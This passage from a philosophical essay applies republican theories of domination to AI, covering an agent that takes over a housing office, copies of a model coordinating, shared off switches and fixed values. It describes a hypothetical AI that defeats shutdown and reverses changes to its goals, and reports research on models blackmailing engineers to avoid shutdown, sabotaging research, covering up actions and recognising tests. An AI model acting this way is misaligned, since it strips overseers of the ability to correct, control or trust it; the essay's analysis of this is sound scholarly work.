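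The standard reply is that structures make domination possible but do not themselves dominate. Lovett imagines an island where a few slave masters repent and sail away. The people they leave behind may be poor and hungry, but he thinks nobody dominates them any longer. Lovett and Pettit allow us to say that a structure dominates "in a derived sense", meaning that it helps some agents dominate others. They also agree that many people share responsibility for such structures. Northerners who enforced the Fugitive Slave Act helped keep slavery going even if they owned no slaves.

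Hasan objects that this makes the slaver little different from a bandit, since each has uncontrolled power over a victim and the law backing the slaver becomes incidental. The objection seems too strong, because Pettit's account of degrees of domination already ranks the slaver's lasting advantage above the bandit's lucky opportunity. The island is a harder case for Pettit. If its laws still permitted slavery, new masters could arrive at any time, and it sounds odd to call the islanders free in the meantime. Pettit would answer that they are in danger of domination but not yet under it.

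The two sides would often support the same reforms. Pettit says that people may have a just complaint even when no one is to blame, for instance when a new technology makes their hard-earned skills worthless. They can address the complaint to the state, which is able to put things right. In *Who Should Fight Domination?*, Gädeke assigns political responsibility more widely, to those who dominate, those who are dominated and those on the edges, for structures that they all help to reproduce. Either theory might support the same new lending law to help the woman with the low score. The theories differ over whether she was unfree before the law passed, and Pettit's answer has the advantage of keeping unfreedom distinct from bad luck in a market.

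### When the operator loses control

The right answer can also change while the software stays the same. Suppose the tenants in the housing office example have no way to appeal the language-model agent's decisions. At first the office can stop the agent within the hour and have its own staff process the claims. It can also retrain the agent whenever it dislikes the results. The office is the master, and the agent works for it much as a bailiff would. A tenant who wants to keep receiving payments should worry about what the head of the office wants.

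Ten years later the office has let its caseworkers go. The agent runs the payments, the records and the computers the office would need to retrain it, and it can reverse any change to its goals. The head of the office still has the legal authority to switch it off, but every attempt fails, so the agent is now the master. The tenants may hardly notice, since they had no say before and have none now, and a benevolent agent might treat them better than the office did. But while a tribunal with power over the office could have made the tenants freer in the first year, its orders would now be useless because the office could not carry them out.

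The result is stranger if the office instead loses control of its formula because the software is so old that nobody knows how to change it. The formula has no will, so it cannot become the master, and the office no longer decides who gets paid. On a strict reading of the agent-based theory, the tenants therefore became freer when the last person who understood the software retired. Structural theorists can fairly call this absurd. A defender of the standard view could reply that a government able to replace the whole scheme still has power over the tenants' rent, but that reply works only while such a government exists.

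Tenants could also have two masters at once. Somewhere between the first year and the tenth, the agent might decide thousands of claims a day while the office checked a few dozen. The office could still order the agent to freeze anyone's payments, but the agent could also freeze them on its own judgement until the office learned of a mistake and stopped it. Each could interfere with the tenants before the other could prevent it, and the tenants would control neither, just as enslaved field workers could be under both an owner and an overseer. If the office had to approve each freeze in advance, the agent would go back to being its instrument. A faster off switch would also reduce the agent's power over the tenants, but not the office's.

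## Whether a power that will probably never be used makes people unfree

The agent that took over the housing office could freeze any tenant's payments. Suppose it has never done so and almost certainly never will. Republicans would still call it the tenants' master. Critics who think of freedom as non-interference reply that a remote danger hardly reduces freedom.

### The gentle giant

The philosopher Matthew Kramer argues against the republicans with the case of a gentle giant, who could subdue everyone around him but never would. *Freedom and the Rule of Law* (Kramer 2010) describes him as a diffident recluse. His power might come from his strength, or from a lineage or talent that would attract a crowd of loyal followers if he let them gather. But he is so unwilling to take advantage of anyone that his neighbours never change their behaviour to suit him. Kramer thinks it is a distortion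 to say that the giant has severely curtailed their freedom.

Kramer holds that you are free to do something if you are able to do it, and unfree to do it if you would be able to but other people's actions, or their dispositions to act, prevent you. A guard who would stop you at the gate therefore makes you unfree to leave, even if you never go near it. The giant is strong enough to stop his neighbours but has no disposition to, so he doesn't prevent them from doing anything.

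Real masters are less dependable than the giant. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, explain that Kramer and Carter handle doubtful cases by asking, for each thing a person might do, how likely other people would be to stop them if they tried. The likelier the interference, the more it reduces the person's freedom, so interference that is possible but very unlikely reduces it very little.

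Kramer and Carter also count combinations of options. The philosopher Joel Feinberg compared liberties to railway lines, where the choice made at one junction may lead to a main line with many branches or to a siding. Suppose a wife can spend the evening at the theatre, with friends or at a political meeting, and can either flatter her husband beforehand or not, which makes six combinations. If he would lock her in unless she flattered him, she has only three, although she can still go to any of the three places. She can no longer go to the meeting without showing deference, for example. Kramer believes that such lost combinations account for everything republicans rightly dislike about domination, and that his theory can count them without treating domination itself as unfreedom. The giant demands no deference, so his neighbours lose no combinations.

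Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, goes further and argues that having a master is already actual interference. Prison walls interfere with a prisoner even when he sits still, because they would stop him if he tried to leave. Goldwater thinks a master interferes with a slave in the same way, so no master can be non-interfering. The comparison fits a master who would punish disobedience but not the giant, because a cell whose door opened whenever anyone pushed it would not confine anyone.

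Carter and Shnayderman accept that a slave could be virtually as free as anyone else, but only under extreme conditions. The master must be extremely unlikely to interfere, whatever the slave does, and extremely unlikely to sell the slave, give them away, or die without arranging their release. They call this scenario "mind-bogglingly unrealistic", partly because such a master would have no obvious reason not to free the slave at once. For an AI, the corresponding conditions would be that it wouldn't interfere whatever people did, that nobody could buy, steal or retrain it, and that no less friendly version would replace it, but benevolence secures only the first of these.

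### An invented example: twenty options

Suppose an AI runs a city's services and controls twenty of a resident's options, such as whether she can travel, rent a flat or publish an article. For each option, there is a 0.1 per cent chance in any year that the AI would block it against her wishes if she tried to take it. Her expected loss is

20 × 0.001 = 0.02 options a year.

On the probability view, she has the equivalent of 19.98 options out of twenty and is almost entirely free. Kramer's own calculation would be more complicated, because it would count combinations, but with risks this small the result would be much the same. On the republican view, she holds all twenty options at the AI's discretion, because it could close any of them whenever it liked and she could do nothing about it. Pettit wouldn't express her loss as a single number, because undominated choices differ in too many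 respects to add up easily.

The calculation leaves out how risk accumulates. A yearly risk of 0.1 per cent grows to almost 5 per cent over fifty years. It also doesn't distinguish isolated mistakes by the AI from a one-in-a-thousand chance that it turns on the resident and closes all twenty options at once, since the expected loss is the same. Defenders of the probability view could give the second danger extra weight, but they would have to explain why.

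Republicans would also want to know where the 0.1 per cent comes from. The chance that the AI interferes is the chance that it wants to, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it does. A benevolent AI that nobody could stop might have a 0.1 per cent chance of wanting to interfere and be certain of success. A hostile AI behind excellent safeguards might have a 50 per cent chance of wanting to and a 0.2 per cent chance of succeeding. Both risks are 0.1 per cent, so the expected loss is the same.

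Lovett and Pettit deny that republicans neglect probability. They want protections that make interference as unlikely as possible in any situation where the powerful party wants to interfere, however improbable that situation is. They would therefore look at each AI's chance of success if it tried to interfere, which is 100 per cent for the benevolent AI and 0.2 per cent for the hostile one, and judge that the resident is much freer under the hostile AI. This sounds perverse in an ordinary year, when neither AI does anything to her, but more sensible if she learns that the AI has just turned against her, because only the safeguards could then protect her.

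In practice nobody would know these percentages. Carter and Shnayderman quote Kramer's advice that anyone who wants to make oppression unlikely should usually stop people from accumulating so much power. The two sides would therefore often recommend the same thing. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, Carter (2008) asks whether power and unfreedom are the same phenomenon or separate ones that tend to occur together. If they are separate, the evidence that they occur together comes from human rulers, so a benevolent AI might be an exception, as the giant is.

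The probability view has an advantage when a power threatens some people more than others. Carter and Shnayderman compare two people under the US Patriot Act, which gave the executive new powers. Joe is a white Christian who works for an insurance company in rural South Dakota. Musa is a devout Muslim from Pakistan who is studying nuclear physics in the United States. Carter and Shnayderman use the case against Christian List and Laura Valentini's theory that the mere possibility of a constraint can make a person unfree. They argue that this theory must treat the Act as reducing Joe's and Musa's freedom equally, although the government is far more likely to use its powers against Musa. The same problem would arise with an AI that was benevolent on the whole but more likely to misjudge members of one group. Pettit can say that Musa is worse off than Joe, but it is harder for him to explain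 why Musa is less free.

### Whether flattery can make anyone free

If freedom depends on how likely interference is, people can apparently make themselves freer by getting their masters to like them. Pettit finds this absurd. He says that nobody becomes free by "cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet" (quoted in Simpson 2017, *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*).

Carter and Kramer can answer by pointing to the combinations of actions that a person loses. A wife who flatters her husband every evening still can't go to the meeting without flattering him, so she has not regained that combination. This answer works only while she has to keep flattering him. If one year of flattery won his lasting devotion, he would be unlikely to interfere whatever she did afterwards, and Carter and Kramer would have to say that flattery had made her free.

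Pettit's argument is much weaker when the power belongs to an AI that flattery doesn't sway. If pleasing the AI doesn't change the odds that it will interfere, the probability view no longer implies that people could gain freedom by ingratiating themselves. Pettit can still say that they depend on the AI's goodwill. But the two sides disagree about whether such dependence makes people unfree, and the point about flattery doesn't help to settle that.

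However, a benevolent AI might encourage a different kind of ingratiation. If it sometimes steps in for people's own good, they will find it useful to seem sensible. A resident who likes to climb without a rope might hide her plans, or pretend to be more cautious than she is, because the AI stops people it considers reckless. She can't both climb and be open about it, which even Kramer would count as a lost combination of options. An AI would be like the gentle giant only if it were as unwilling to protect people from themselves as to harm them.

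### Carers, coalitions and mobs

Other critics argue that if an unused power is enough for domination, nearly everyone dominates nearly everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several versions of this charge. Marilyn Friedman points out that a devoted carer could infect a wound instead of cleaning it, or throw a patient down the stairs. Pettit accepts part of this charge, since he has written that in a state of nature caring parents dominate their children just as uncaring ones do.

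Friedman responds by counting only actual or attempted interference as domination. By this definition, the carers do not dominate the people in their care, but Victoria Costa objects that neither does a husband whose wife escapes interference by charming him or keeping out of his way. The objection is weaker in the case of an AI that people had no need to charm or avoid.

Keith Dowding argues that, whatever you want to do, some other people could always stop you if they joined forces. If these possible coalitions dominate you, domination is a permanent part of social life, and it makes little sense to call it an injustice.

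Simpson argues that republicans can't avoid this result. He imagines three masters and a slave who is strong enough to resist any one of them but not two together. If one master wants to attack and the other two are benevolent, the slave clearly depends on those two not to join in. Simpson then makes all three benevolent. Two masters would now have to turn against the slave before he was in danger, but he still does as he likes only because the masters let him, and he would still be wise to stay on good terms with them.

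Simpson's real-world example is a young Dalit man drawing water from a village well that upper-caste families also use. Within living memory, mobs have lynched Dalits for this. Suppose every villager has since come to reject caste, and the man draws water without thinking of danger. Only the villagers' convictions have changed, and Pettit holds that a powerful party's convictions are not enough to end domination. Ending it requires an external check on that party or an inner barrier as disabling as a phobia. Simpson concludes that the man is still unfree by Pettit's own standard.

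The problem affects the foundations of the republican state, because Pettit relies on citizens to resist a government that stops answering to them. Simpson replies that citizens powerful enough to do this could also crush any individual. He concludes that freedom must depend partly on other people's virtue, as older republicans believed. If he is right, an AI's good character may matter to whether people under it are free. And if possible mobs already dominate everyone, a benevolent superintelligence would be one more dominating power among many.

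### When a group has the power to act

Republican theorists reply in part that only agents can dominate, and that a class of students who could together drive their professor out of the room is not a group agent. This doesn't fully answer Simpson, because people can act together without forming a lasting organisation, as protesters do.

Lovett and Pettit therefore ask what a group needs before it has the ability to act. They imagine a woman who jogs through the same park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could overpower her, but none could do it alone. Even if two of them want to attack her, they cannot do it as a team until each knows what the other wants and both know of a plan, such as a time and place to meet. In a healthy society it is risky to sound out a stranger about an assault, so they will probably never find out about each other. If they did share a plan, they would have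 power over the jogger whether or not they acted on it.

Lovett later called a group a "latent team" if it has already solved such coordination problems or is about to. The encyclopedia's example is a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet. The diners have never discussed him, but each can expect the others and the staff to help throw him out. Lovett and Pettit describe a similar case, in which a Black customer enters a café full of white people in the American South in the early twentieth century. Everyone there knows that if one customer orders him out, the rest will back that customer up, so they dominate him even if they let him stay.

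This reply is more convincing for the jogger than for the man at the well. Lovett and Pettit say that memories of successful protest give people a blueprint for resisting a government, but memories of lynching might give villagers a blueprint too. Lovett and Pettit also admit that some groups could so easily become able to act that people already have good reason to fear them. They classify this as a danger of future domination. That is consistent, but it means their account does not count a frightened person as dominated.

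Republicans can also answer that a power counts only if its holder could use it without penalty, or in Pettit's words, "with little or no difficulty or danger". A carer who would go to prison for hurting a patient lacks this kind of power, and so does a passer-by with a kitchen knife. Carter and Shnayderman object that a stabbing takes away your freedom whether or not the police catch the attacker. They add that someone might always seize the state and escape punishment, so if mere possibilities count, nobody is free even in a republic. Kramer similarly points out that officials could join together to abandon the law that protects everyone else.

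Republicans have to concede that protection is never complete, and decide how much is enough. This makes their theory depend on probability again, since a law protects the patient better the more likely the courts are to enforce it. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* argues that the idea of a capacity to interfere is either far too broad or collapses into a theory about interference. Lovett and Pettit can resist the collapse because they judge protections by how well they would work against someone who wanted to interfere, regardless of how likely anyone is to want to.

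### Thousands of copies and a shared off switch

Suppose five thousand copies of one model work in a country's banks, clinics and housing offices. No single copy could do much to a resident, but together they could shut her out of almost everything. The copies are benevolent and don't want to do this. On Lovett and Pettit's account, her freedom still depends on whether the copies would know of one another's wishes and have a plan if they did want to shut her out.

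The jogger is safe from most pairs of neighbours because neither neighbour knows the other's intentions and both are afraid to ask. Copies of a model have less need to ask. If an update turned one copy against the resident, it would probably turn the others too, and each copy could work this out. They might also arrive at the same plan, since they reason in similar ways. They could therefore be a latent team without exchanging a message. But copies with different instructions and information may behave differently, and a copy may not know what the others can do. Giving each copy narrow permissions and no way to contact the rest would make them more like the jogger's neighbours. If they shared a memory and took orders from a central program, they would be closer to a single agent.

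Republicans should apply the same conditions to people who might feel safe because they could jointly switch the system off. If switching it off would take a thousand engineers acting at once, and each doubts that the others would join in, the engineers are only a possible team and do not yet have the power to do it. They would need an agreed signal, a rehearsed procedure, and good reason to expect one another to follow it.

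Lovett and Pettit think that a people can lose its ability to resist a government if the authorities intimidate it, or if bread and circuses make it too comfortable to care. A benevolent AI would not intimidate anyone, but it might make people very comfortable. People would also have no memory of an earlier success in resisting AI to guide them, unless they had practised on weaker systems.

A team that could switch off the AI would have some power over everyone who relied on it. Lovett and Pettit answer Simpson's worry about citizens by arguing that people ready to resist a lawless government would not follow someone who called for an attack on a random individual. A team with an off switch can't fully separate resisting the AI from harming individuals, because stopping the AI would also cut off a patient whose medicine it supplies. But the team could not single her out, so it would have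 far less power over her than the AI has.

### Which theories still condemn the unused power

Republicans have replies to the charge that they find domination everywhere, but those replies do not apply to a superintelligence that nobody could stop. Carers face the courts, and strangers in a café have no plan to act together. The superintelligence would face no such check and would need no accomplices. Pettit and Lovett can therefore hold that it would dominate people, however kind it was, even though the carer and the strangers do not. A weaker AI is different if its operator would stop and retrain it as soon as it interfered with anyone. The operator might dominate people through such an AI, but the AI itself would have little power to interfere as it pleased.

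The table compares the verdicts on two benevolent AI systems that have never interfered with anyone and almost certainly never will. In both cases, people do not have to change their behaviour to avoid interference.

| What makes people unfree | A superintelligence that nobody could stop or punish | An AI that its operator would promptly stop |
|---|---|---|
| Any possible interference (List and Valentini, as Carter and Shnayderman read them) | Unfree | Unfree |
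| Power to interfere without serious difficulty or penalty (Lovett and Pettit) | Unfree | Free of the AI, though perhaps not of the operator |
| Probable interference, including lost combinations (Kramer and Carter) | Almost entirely free | Almost entirely free |
| Actual or attempted interference (Friedman) | Free | Free |

On a theory that counts every possible interference, both systems make people unfree, but so does a knife in the kitchen drawer, so we learn little about AI in particular from it. Lovett and Pettit's version does single out the superintelligence. The gentle giant is still a problem for it, because he too could do as he liked without fear of anyone, and many people will agree with Kramer that his neighbours are free. Republicans can reply that real neighbours would have police to protect them from a giant. If he were too strong for the police as well, republicans would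 have to call his neighbours unfree, and anyone who finds that unbelievable has the same reason to doubt that a benevolent superintelligence makes people unfree.

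## Whether built-in benevolence takes the power away

The gentle giant's neighbours depend on his character, but illness, drink or years of provocation might turn him against them. Designers could hope to avoid this risk with an AI by building it so that it could never want to harm anyone. If they succeeded, they might say that the machine had no power to harm people and so did not dominate anyone.

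### Will not, would never want to, cannot

Three hypothetical babysitters are each alone with a small child who keeps screaming. Anna is tempted to slap the child, but she has decided not to and will keep to her decision. Ben is so gentle that slapping the child would never occur to him, however long the screaming went on. Clara has a rare condition that makes her arms go limp whenever she tries to hit someone, so she cannot slap the child.

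The child is equally safe with each of them this evening. Republicans would still distinguish Clara from the other two, because Anna and Ben can both slap him. Carlsmith (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. Developers can try to control a system's motivations, so that it behaves well even where it could get away with behaving badly, or they can try to control its options. An AI with the right motivations would be like Ben, while one with no access to anyone's bank account would be like Clara, at least with respect to bank accounts.

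Luck hopes that you, his reader, are incapable of forming a genuine desire to torture an innocent child for fun. If so, you differ from both Clara and Ben. Unlike Clara, you have working arms. Ben could presumably come to want to slap a child, even though he never will, but you could not come to want to torture one. An AI whose designers had made it incapable of wanting to harm people would be in your position.

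### When an inner restraint counts

Pettit argued in 2012 that an inner restraint removes someone's power to do something only if it makes them unable to do it, as a phobia can. A woman with a severe fear of heights may be unable to walk across a plank between two roofs, even though her legs would carry her. Ordinary scruples don't have this effect, so a customs officer who would be ashamed to take a bribe can still take it. Pettit needs the condition to be strict because the kindly master's kindness is also an inner restraint, and if it were enough to remove his power, he would no longer be a master.

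A person who is incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun seems to meet the condition. Pettit could then say that children are not at this person's mercy in that respect, which sounds right. But an observer would find it hard to distinguish this incapacity from very firm scruples, since neither kind of person ever tortures a child for fun.

The incapacity in Luck's example is also narrow, because it rules out only one motive for hurting a child. The same person might hold a child down for a painful injection, or do something much worse if a kidnapper convinced them that ten other children would otherwise die. Someone who is afraid of heights, by contrast, could cross the plank for very few reasons, if any.

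Suppose a benevolent AI cannot form any desire that it believes to be bad for the people it looks after. It could still stop the resident who likes to climb without a rope, so its fixed benevolence leaves its power to interfere intact and even gives it a reason to use that power. To meet Pettit's condition, the designers would instead have to disable the AI's ability to interfere in ways that the resident does not control. The AI would then have to let her climb, and some people would consider it less benevolent for doing so.

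### Sparrow's distinction

Sparrow considers an AI that would never act against people's wishes because it would never want to. It would have to come into existence wanting to serve their interests, and never want to change its own motivations. There is some reason to think this motivation would last, since an AI that cared about people could foresee that they would suffer if it stopped caring, and would therefore try not to stop. Sparrow holds that people living under this AI would still be unfree, because it could destroy them if it wanted to. To preserve their freedom, the AI would have to be unable to act against their interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to.

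The trouble with this distinction is that "it could if it wanted to" is true of both machines. Making a desire impossible does not reduce an AI's control of the electricity grid. If having power only means that you would succeed if you wanted to, then the AI that cannot want to do harm has as much power as the other one, and Sparrow should say that people under it are unfree too. If having power also requires being able to want to use it, he can say that they are free, but he then has to explain why people are unfree under an AI that could want to harm them but certainly never will. Sparrow concedes that an AI with guaranteed motives pushes republican intuitions, and our understanding of free will and possibility, "to their limits".

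The fear of heights example suggests that the second reading of power is better. The woman would cross the plank if she chose to, but she can't cross it. So an AI that really could not want to interfere with people would lack the power to do so and would not dominate them.

It is harder to say what "really could not" requires. We can easily imagine Ben having the change of mind that republicans ask about, since a head injury might cause it. For an AI whose design rules out the desire, we have to imagine that someone altered the design or that the designers made a mistake. Neither is far-fetched, and people can alter software much more easily than a babysitter. The AI's incapacity would count for more if the AI stopped working altogether when anyone tampered with its motives, as Clara's arms do when she tries to hit someone.

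### Whether a being with fixed desires is an agent

Sparrow also thinks it is unclear whether an AI with hard-wired limits on what it can desire would be an agent, and therefore whether it would be "genuinely" intelligent. If it would not be an agent, then nobody can build a superintelligence that is both an agent and incapable of wanting to harm us.

Luck replies that being unable to want to torture a child does not stop you from being an agent. He admits that this is only one desire, and that Sparrow may be thinking of an AI incapable of a great many. But a perfectly good and perfectly rational being would be incapable of any immoral or irrational desire, and philosophers of religion who conceive of God this way do not usually deny that he is an agent.

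Sparrow could answer that a perfect being's limits come from its own understanding of what is good, while engineers would impose an AI's limits from outside. The difference is real, but it probably doesn't stop the AI from being an agent. People get many of their limits from genes and upbringing they did not choose, and we still count them as agents. An AI that could pursue ten thousand goals but not cruel ones would also satisfy Pettit's definition of an agent.

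Even if Sparrow were right to doubt that an AI with fixed desires is an agent, this would help his argument less than it seems to. On Pettit's theory only an agent can be someone's master, so people would have to worry only about whoever directed the AI.

His other doubts are practical. He thinks designers probably could not impose such limits on a superintelligence, even if the limits are possible in principle. He also warns that locking in an AI's motives raises the risk that its fixed idea of our interests will differ from our own. He compares this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that is built to make paperclips and uses people as raw material because nobody thought to tell it not to.

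An AI's idea of what is good for people can be wrong without being crude. If designers in 1850 had fixed that idea, it would probably have included views about marriage, work and race that few people now accept, and the AI would still be sincerely acting on them today. Designers could instead fix a more abstract aim, such as giving people whatever they want on reflection, and the results would change as people did. But the AI would have to decide what counts as reflection, and if its answer was also fixed and mistaken, nobody could correct it.

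### How firmly training fixes values

Developers train current language models on examples, documents and rewards rather than programming desires into them. They then test whether a model behaves as they hoped in situations that the training didn't cover. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed evidence on how well this works.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure that had appeared in Claude and in other companies' models. They placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it had a strong goal and could reach it unethically, by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, acted unethically 22 per cent of the time, averaged over these tests. The team then retrained it on different sets of material and ran the tests again.

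| What the model trained on | Amount of text | Unethical choices afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No additional material | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well and explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More dilemmas with ethical reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
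| Conversations in which an AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Thousands of examples of good behaviour had little effect on their own, but examples that included the reasons had a large effect. In the advice conversations, the user had to make a difficult choice and the AI only gave advice. Training on them still made the model behave better when it faced dilemmas of its own, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of forbidden acts. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's intended values and on stories about AIs behaving well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

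Other results suggest the values were less firmly fixed than the best figures imply. Training on dilemmas that closely resembled the tests improved scores on those tests but not on separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4 also sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, whereas a person's inability to want to torture children does not usually depend on what others call them.

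The improvements survived a further round of training, but that round was also meant to make the model harmless, so it doesn't show that the values would survive training by someone who wanted to remove them. Opus 4.5 made no unethical choices in the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests, but the team describes this result as "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations".

The problem persists in more recent models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies the internals of models, partly to predict how training will affect their behaviour. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow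 contexts.

Test results are also becoming harder to interpret, because models can tell when a situation looks like a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96 per cent of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). This doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result, but a test that a model recognises mainly shows how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested. The institute says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended.

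For current systems, the evidence supports at most a version of "will not", namely that a well-trained model rarely does certain harmful things in the situations researchers have tried. It does not support "would never want to", let alone "cannot". Even if a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could, with 95 per cent confidence, still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million decisions. That figure also assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the tests.

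None of this settles whether an AI with truly fixed values would be a master. Researchers might one day learn to read a model's motives from its internal workings and prove that some desires could never arise. Pettit and his critics would still disagree about whether people living under it were free, as they do about the giant, unless they agreed that an AI that could never want to interfere does not have the option to. The experiments do show that nobody can yet defend an existing system on the grounds that its values are fixed.

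### Values that the operator can change

Even if an AI cannot change its own mind, the people who live under it have to ask whether someone else could alter it. Suppose the housing office's agent is built so that it can never be motivated to stop payments to a tenant who qualifies for them, but the office can retrain it over a weekend. The agent may not dominate anyone, but the tenants are still at the mercy of the office, just as they would be if it employed a bailiff of perfect integrity whom it could replace at short notice.

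Anthropic, for example, sets out the values it wants Claude to have in *Claude's Constitution*, which it uses in training. People outside the company and several Claude models contributed to the text, but Anthropic treats it as the final authority on its vision for Claude. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced a new version in January 2026. The company also makes some specialised models that do not fully fit the document, and its *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) adds that each Claude model reflects a slightly different approach to training its character. A person who relies on Claude may find each change an improvement, but on the republican view they still depend on the company's willingness to keep making good ones.

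Retraining can also take little time and computing power. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI systems look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad conduct in a model, including deception and flattery. Each attempt involved about thirty minutes of training on a single processor, and the best methods significantly reduced all ten. Whoever can do this can presumably also use brief training to remove some of a model's honesty.

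An operator could give up this power by making the AI's values impossible for anyone to change. The tenants would then no longer depend on what the head of the office wanted. But if the AI were mistaken about what is good for them, the office could not correct it, and Sparrow's worry about locked-in motives would fully apply. If the office keeps the power to correct the AI, the tenants need some control over how the office uses that power, and the AI's good character cannot give them that control.

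## What control over an AI its subjects would need

Republicans agree that tenants are unfree if a housing office or its AI can treat them however it likes, but disagree about what must constrain that power for the tenants to be free.

### Three accounts of arbitrary power

According to Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, Pettit's earlier account treats power as arbitrary when nothing compels its holder to follow the avowed interests of the people under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Samuel Arnold and John Harris consider this Pettit's best account and defend a version of it based on what is good for everyone as citizens.

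In Pettit's later account, the people affected must control the power themselves, as Andrea did when she gave Bob her keys, or at least have an equal share in controlling it.

Lovett departs from the main republican view in *What counts as arbitrary power?*, where he holds that power is not arbitrary as long as effective rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it and everyone concerned knows what they are. The people under the power need not have chosen the rules. Lovett imagines a society in which one group has far more power than the others and uses it as it pleases. The weaker groups cannot challenge its supremacy, so they ask only that it write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The powerful group agrees because it expects the rules to favour it anyway. Lovett thinks the weaker groups are now less dominated, although the rules do not express their will.

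### An invented example: the housing AI

Suppose an AI allocates a city's public housing. A charitable trust publishes the rules, which rank households by overcrowding, health, and distance from work and school. The trust's charter requires it to house people according to need and to give a year's notice of any change to the rules. Independent judges enforce the charter and the rules. Families wait half as long as they did under human officials, and most like their flats. But the trust's directors choose their own successors, and no tenant can change the rules. One tenant, Rosa, wants to live near her sister, who looks after her children, but the rules give no weight to living near relatives.

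On the interests account, Rosa is probably free, because the judges force the AI to serve tenants well. She could object that the rules ignore an interest she avows. Arnold and Harris could answer that the test is the good of all citizens, and that a rule favouring relatives might shut newcomers out of the best districts. On Lovett's account she is also free, or nearly so, since she can work out her place in the queue and does not have to please anyone to keep it. On Pettit's later account she is unfree, because she and the other tenants have no share in controlling the trust.

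The verdicts change if we alter the case.

| Version of the case | Interests (Arnold and Harris) | Control (later Pettit) | Known rules (Lovett) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges enforce good rules that tenants cannot change | Free | Unfree | Free |
| The AI allocates well, but can ignore the rules whenever it thinks best | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |
| Judges enforce rules that tenants cannot change and that put an ethnic minority last | Minority unfree | Minority unfree | Minority free, though treated unjustly |
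| Judges enforce good rules that tenants share in controlling | Free | Free | Free |

Many people will find Lovett's verdict on the minority hard to accept, because the minority would still be living on terms that others set without consulting them. In 2010 he said that even apartheid might have stopped dominating people if the regime had kept strictly to explicit rules, though it would still have oppressed them. His later claim, that any public constraint on one party's ability to frustrate another's choices may reduce domination, is more modest and much easier to believe. If a neighbour who used to be able to whip you may now only put you in the stocks, you are less at his mercy, whoever made the rule.

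Lovett objects that the interests account risks turning a concern about domination into a concern about the common good. If the AI serves the common good, tenants have nothing left to complain about, which is close to what defenders of the kindly master say. People also disagree about what the common good is, so somebody has to decide whether it includes living near family, and the interests account doesn't require that the tenants decide.

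Pettit's later account explains what Rosa lacks, although her share of control would be tiny in a city with fifty thousand tenants. People who think good homes and predictable rules are enough for freedom will not accept this account. The choice between the accounts matters less for a superintelligence that nobody could stop, because nothing would force it to follow people's interests, their instructions or its own published rules.

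### Explanation and consultation

An early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on republicanism describes a dominated person as someone whose welfare depends on other people's decisions and who has "no come-back" against them. We can judge proposed AI safeguards by whether they would give Rosa a come-back.

Maas (2024) argues in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* that it would not be enough for the AI to explain every decision, and gives the example of a dictator who explains when, how and why he will interfere with his subjects. They understand him better than they would a secretive dictator, but nothing forces him to serve their interests. Rosa would be in much the same position if she only got a ten-page letter explaining why her new flat was across the city from her sister's.

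The letter could still help Rosa appeal if it showed that the AI had counted two children instead of three, provided there was somewhere to appeal to. How much a letter can reveal depends on why the AI is hard to understand. Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access to it. His example of hidden reasoning is COMPAS, a program that helps American judges estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. Its developer claimed the way it worked as a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using it in sentencing, with warnings about its limitations, but could not make the developer disclose how it worked. A superintelligence might hide nothing and still be unable to explain most of its reasons to people, just as parents cannot explain a mortgage to a toddler.

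The trust could also consult tenants before changing the rules. Maas points out that the people who develop and run AI systems are mostly free to ignore public input, so participation does not in itself give anyone power. She wants laws that force them to include that input. Public participation in setting an AI's values would need the same legal backing.

Under a European Union consultation procedure, the European Commission must review a draft law if enough national parliaments object that it deals with matters member states should handle themselves, but the Commission may then keep the draft unchanged. Rost describes how twelve parliaments reached this threshold for the first time in 2012, when they objected to a proposed law on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because national governments did not support it. The parliaments got the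 result they wanted without finding out whether their objection had any power. Tenants who advised a benevolent AI could likewise go for years without finding out whether their advice had any power, because the AI's aims would often match theirs.

### Appeal, exit and rival AIs

An appeal can give Rosa recourse if someone other than the AI hears it and can change the decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans usually require that decision-makers give reasons the public can debate, that everyone have an equal opportunity to object, and that impartial forums hear the objections. The legal rights some workers have to get automated decisions reviewed are a partial example.

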